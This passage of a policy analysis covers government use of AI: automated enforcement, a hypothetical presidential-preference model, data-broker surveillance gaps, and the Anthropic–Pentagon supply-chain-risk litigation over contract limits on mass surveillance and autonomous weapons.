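Agencies cannot pursue every violation, so officials have to choose which ones to pursue, and Congress sets harsh penalties on the assumption that they will overlook minor cases. Automated enforcement would remove that room for mercy if a system found every visa overstay and generated an order for each one, even though the law had not changed.

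The remaining mechanism is control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical system he calls TrumpGPT, which he thinks current technology could support. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would use it to check that memos and recommendations fit his priorities, and it would supply a "presidential" view on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits. The president would occasionally review a small sample of decisions to keep the model accurate.

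He may overstate how much of this power would reach the president. The people who choose the training data and decide which cases the president sees could steer thousands of decisions in his name. The NEH case is a crude version of this problem. Fox told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure came from the White House. With the agency's head sidelined, two junior employees made the decisions.

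### The case for direct control

There is a good democratic case for making officials follow orders. Voters elect the president, not programme officers, so an official who stalls a lawful order because she dislikes it is overriding an election. The same stalling would frustrate a president elected to clean up a corrupt agency. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. By that reasoning, Rozenshtein observes, software that applied the president's preferences everywhere would maximise accountability. He considers this conclusion absurd, but he also expects AI to bring faster service, better compliance and less bias. Applicants whose claims depend on which clerk handles them might reasonably prefer a machine.

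This is a strong argument against officials who obstruct policies they merely dislike, but a weaker one against procedures that Congress wrote, because voters elect Congress too. The law creating the NEH gave grant decisions to its chair, with the council's advice, and DOGE had no authority to take them over. Automation does not guarantee fair treatment either. Fox asked the same question about every grant, but the question had no clear meaning, so asking it consistently did little to make the decisions fair.

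Protect Democracy thinks that AI which assists officials could make government faster and better informed, and it does not defend delay for its own sake. Whether AI assists an official or replaces him depends largely on whether he can still say no. An NEH officer who knew the applications could have used ChatGPT's answers as a rough first sort and thrown out the silly ones. McDonald spotted several bad explanations with little help, but he had no power to act on them.

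### What could take the place of the old checks

The fourth premise, that nothing replaces the lost checks, is the least certain. Courts remain a check, and software can provide them with unusually good evidence. Fox's spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answer about each grant, whereas a spoken order might have left no record. But the government did not produce that material at first, and the American Historical Association and its co-plaintiffs also had to ask for sanctions over deleted messages.

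Better design could help before anyone has to sue. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI does not inevitably take responsibility away from the people who use it, and that when it does, the cause is how the institution arranged the work. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* suggests requiring a detailed public disclosure for each government use of AI, as countries such as Canada do. With such a disclosure, grantees would have known from the start that ChatGPT was being used.

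Rozenshtein would add human review of critical decisions and an independent inspector general for AI, but he warns that reviewers can end up approving decisions without scrutiny and inspectors can come under the influence of the agency they oversee. A president could also veto limits on his own power.

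## The legal and contractual limits it defends

Protect Democracy wants legal limits on how the government uses data and AI, and where the law has gaps, it defends limits that companies write into their contracts. In court it has mostly tried to enforce existing privacy rules, and it also advises lawmakers on new rules for AI. The biggest fight has been over contract terms. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its AI.

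### Existing law and new rules

Enforcing existing law, chiefly the Privacy Act, has the advantage of requiring no new legislation. Protect Democracy describes its SNAP suit as an effort to enforce "existing guardrails". However, neither that suit nor the one over DOGE's access produced a final ruling on whether the government acted lawfully.

The group's overview of its technology work names the First and Fourth Amendments as principles for new AI rules but offers no statutory text. A rule based on the Fourth Amendment would presumably require officials to get a judge's approval before searching combined records for a particular person. The First Amendment would stop the government from using AI to punish people for their opinions, but it would also limit lawmakers' power to restrict what people say with AI.

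The overview holds up only one state law as a model, Wisconsin's AB 664, which passed in March 2024 and requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated audio or video. Campaigns can still say what they like, so the law is easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a ban would be. Protect Democracy calls it a logical first step. However, it applies to campaigns and does not stop a government from combining records or replacing officials with software.

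The group's longer-term plan for checks and balances on data and technology is even vaguer, because the overview does not specify which institutions would hold which powers. A warrant is a simple example of such a check, since the officer who wants the data cannot approve the search.

### The data that agencies can buy

Agencies can sometimes avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's past locations from the phone company. But many apps collect similar information, which reaches companies that trade in personal data, known as data brokers. An agency can buy it from a broker without asking a judge.

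Older privacy laws do not close this gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but it does not cover a broker who got the same information another way. The Privacy Act governs records once an agency holds them and does not require a warrant to buy them. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it.

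There is a reason to forbid the government to buy data that any advertiser can buy. Unlike an advertiser, the government can prosecute or deport the people in the data, and the Fourth Amendment exists because the government has that kind of power.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed two bills to address the gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying brokers for records that they would otherwise need a court order to demand. A warrant has to describe what officers may search, so the bill would make it very hard to acquire records of a whole city's movements. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but that Congress ended without a Senate vote.

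The Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced in November 2023, would go further by both limiting purchases and changing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who talk to those foreigners. The bill would generally require officials to get a warrant before searching the collection for an American's communications. It did not reach a vote in that Congress. A narrower warrant amendment failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie.

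Both bills fit Protect Democracy's principles, although its overview mentions neither. More than two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was still complaining in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress had "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy by statute.

### Anthropic's two refusals

This gap helps explain why the word "lawful" mattered so much in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

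The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It told the Pentagon that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". On that view, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection, because the Pentagon could still buy location data on millions of Americans and have Claude analyse it. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. It did not think the model could yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

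The restrictions were purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. They would work only if the Pentagon followed them, or if someone revealed that it had not.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

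Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received this designation as of September.

### The lab's brief and the letter to Congress

Within hours, Protect Democracy's AI lab filed an amicus brief, an argument from people outside the case, on behalf of OpenAI and Google employees. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* that more than 30 had signed in their personal capacities, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Two weeks later, Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) put the number at nearly 50 in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*. The signatories' support carries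 some weight because they worked for Anthropic's competitors, which might have gained from its exclusion. But they shared Anthropic's interest in letting AI companies set their own terms.

The brief calls the technical concerns behind Anthropic's restrictions legitimate and widely recognised among scientists. In a passage quoted in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), it argues that even the best current systems are not safe or reliable enough to choose and kill targets on their own, and opposes making them available for mass surveillance of Americans.

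Better models could weaken the case against autonomous weapons, which depends mostly on the systems making mistakes, but they strengthen the case against mass surveillance. A system that reliably joined scattered records and picked out individuals would avoid the accidental over-collection that worries Anthropic, but it would also make it easier for a government to find its critics.

The brief also defends the use of contracts, and Zeff reports that it presents the limits developers place on their systems as a safeguard while public law is missing. The signatories write that guardrails must exist but that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", so they do not insist on contracts. They also thought the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI's risks and damage American competitiveness.

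Protect Democracy also signed a letter to Congress with more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy figures, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden. The signatories asked for oversight of the Pentagon's threat to use section 3252, one of the two laws. They argued that Congress had written it to keep foreign adversaries out of military systems, and that using it against an American company over a contract dispute would set a "dangerous precedent".

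### Two laws and two results

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in the case before her. The D.C. Circuit, which alone hears challenges under the other law, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

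In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use. Michael had also told Anthropic just after the designation that a deal was "very close", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

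Lin cited a brief from 38 people who work on AI, and who may be the lab's clients, to show that the punishment could silence others. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another supplier. It did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. EFF and other free-speech groups had argued that they are, because making Claude express ideas that Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech. The ruling therefore protects the company's right to argue publicly for its restrictions much more clearly than it protects the restrictions themselves.

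On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

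The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials worry that the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas thought it was because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it was because of the company's public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports Katsas, because it tied the designation to the contract two days before Amodei's statement. But press coverage of the dispute had begun earlier, and the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The memo's complaints about the press are the best evidence for Lin's view, since its author had no need to mention the press if only the contract mattered.

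Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading could apply to any supplier that insists on a limit. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion by deception, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes the Act a potentially coercive tool.

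Both results can stand, because section 3252 has a narrower definition of supply chain risk and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against Lin's March order in California until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and that appeal was still open in October.

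### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), argues that a company cannot sell itself as essential to American power and then decide when the country may use its product. O'Neill holds that decisions about war belong to constitutionally accountable officials and that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure".

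Nobody elected Amodei, and a military that builds its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly; the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If every leading AI company adopted the same restrictions, a few executives would in effect be setting national policy.

But Anthropic stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic had much less than a veto. AFPI's argument is also stronger for the battlefield than for domestic surveillance, where the Constitution restrains the officials who would make the decision.

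Some civil-liberties advocates have a different objection to relying on companies. EFF supported Anthropic in court but does not want a few powerful people to decide in "closed-door contract negotiations" how far the government can watch Americans. An opinion piece in Common Dreams questions whether fundamental rights should depend on a technology company's terms of service, and calls Anthropic an outlier in an industry eager for government money.

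Protect Democracy calls the contractual restrictions "essential in the absence of meaningful legal and oversight mechanisms". It and EFF want public law to do more, and they differ mainly in how much they expect contracts to achieve until then. EFF has good reason to doubt contracts, since a company can change its terms, the government can change its supplier, and Anthropic could not even check whether the Pentagon was complying. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has also made it more expensive for a company to refuse.

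Still, Congress has been slow, and Anthropic's refusal at least made the Pentagon's demand public. Congress could now protect companies that refuse by limiting the 2018 law to sabotage, as Henderson read it. That would not help Americans if another supplier agreed to do the surveillance, so Congress would also have to restrict the surveillance itself.

### The researchers' suit

The lab also represents the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in a lawsuit over immigration policy aimed at technology researchers. Researchers who are not citizens may avoid subjects that anger officials if they think they could lose the right to enter or stay in the country because of their work, even if nobody has ordered them to stop.
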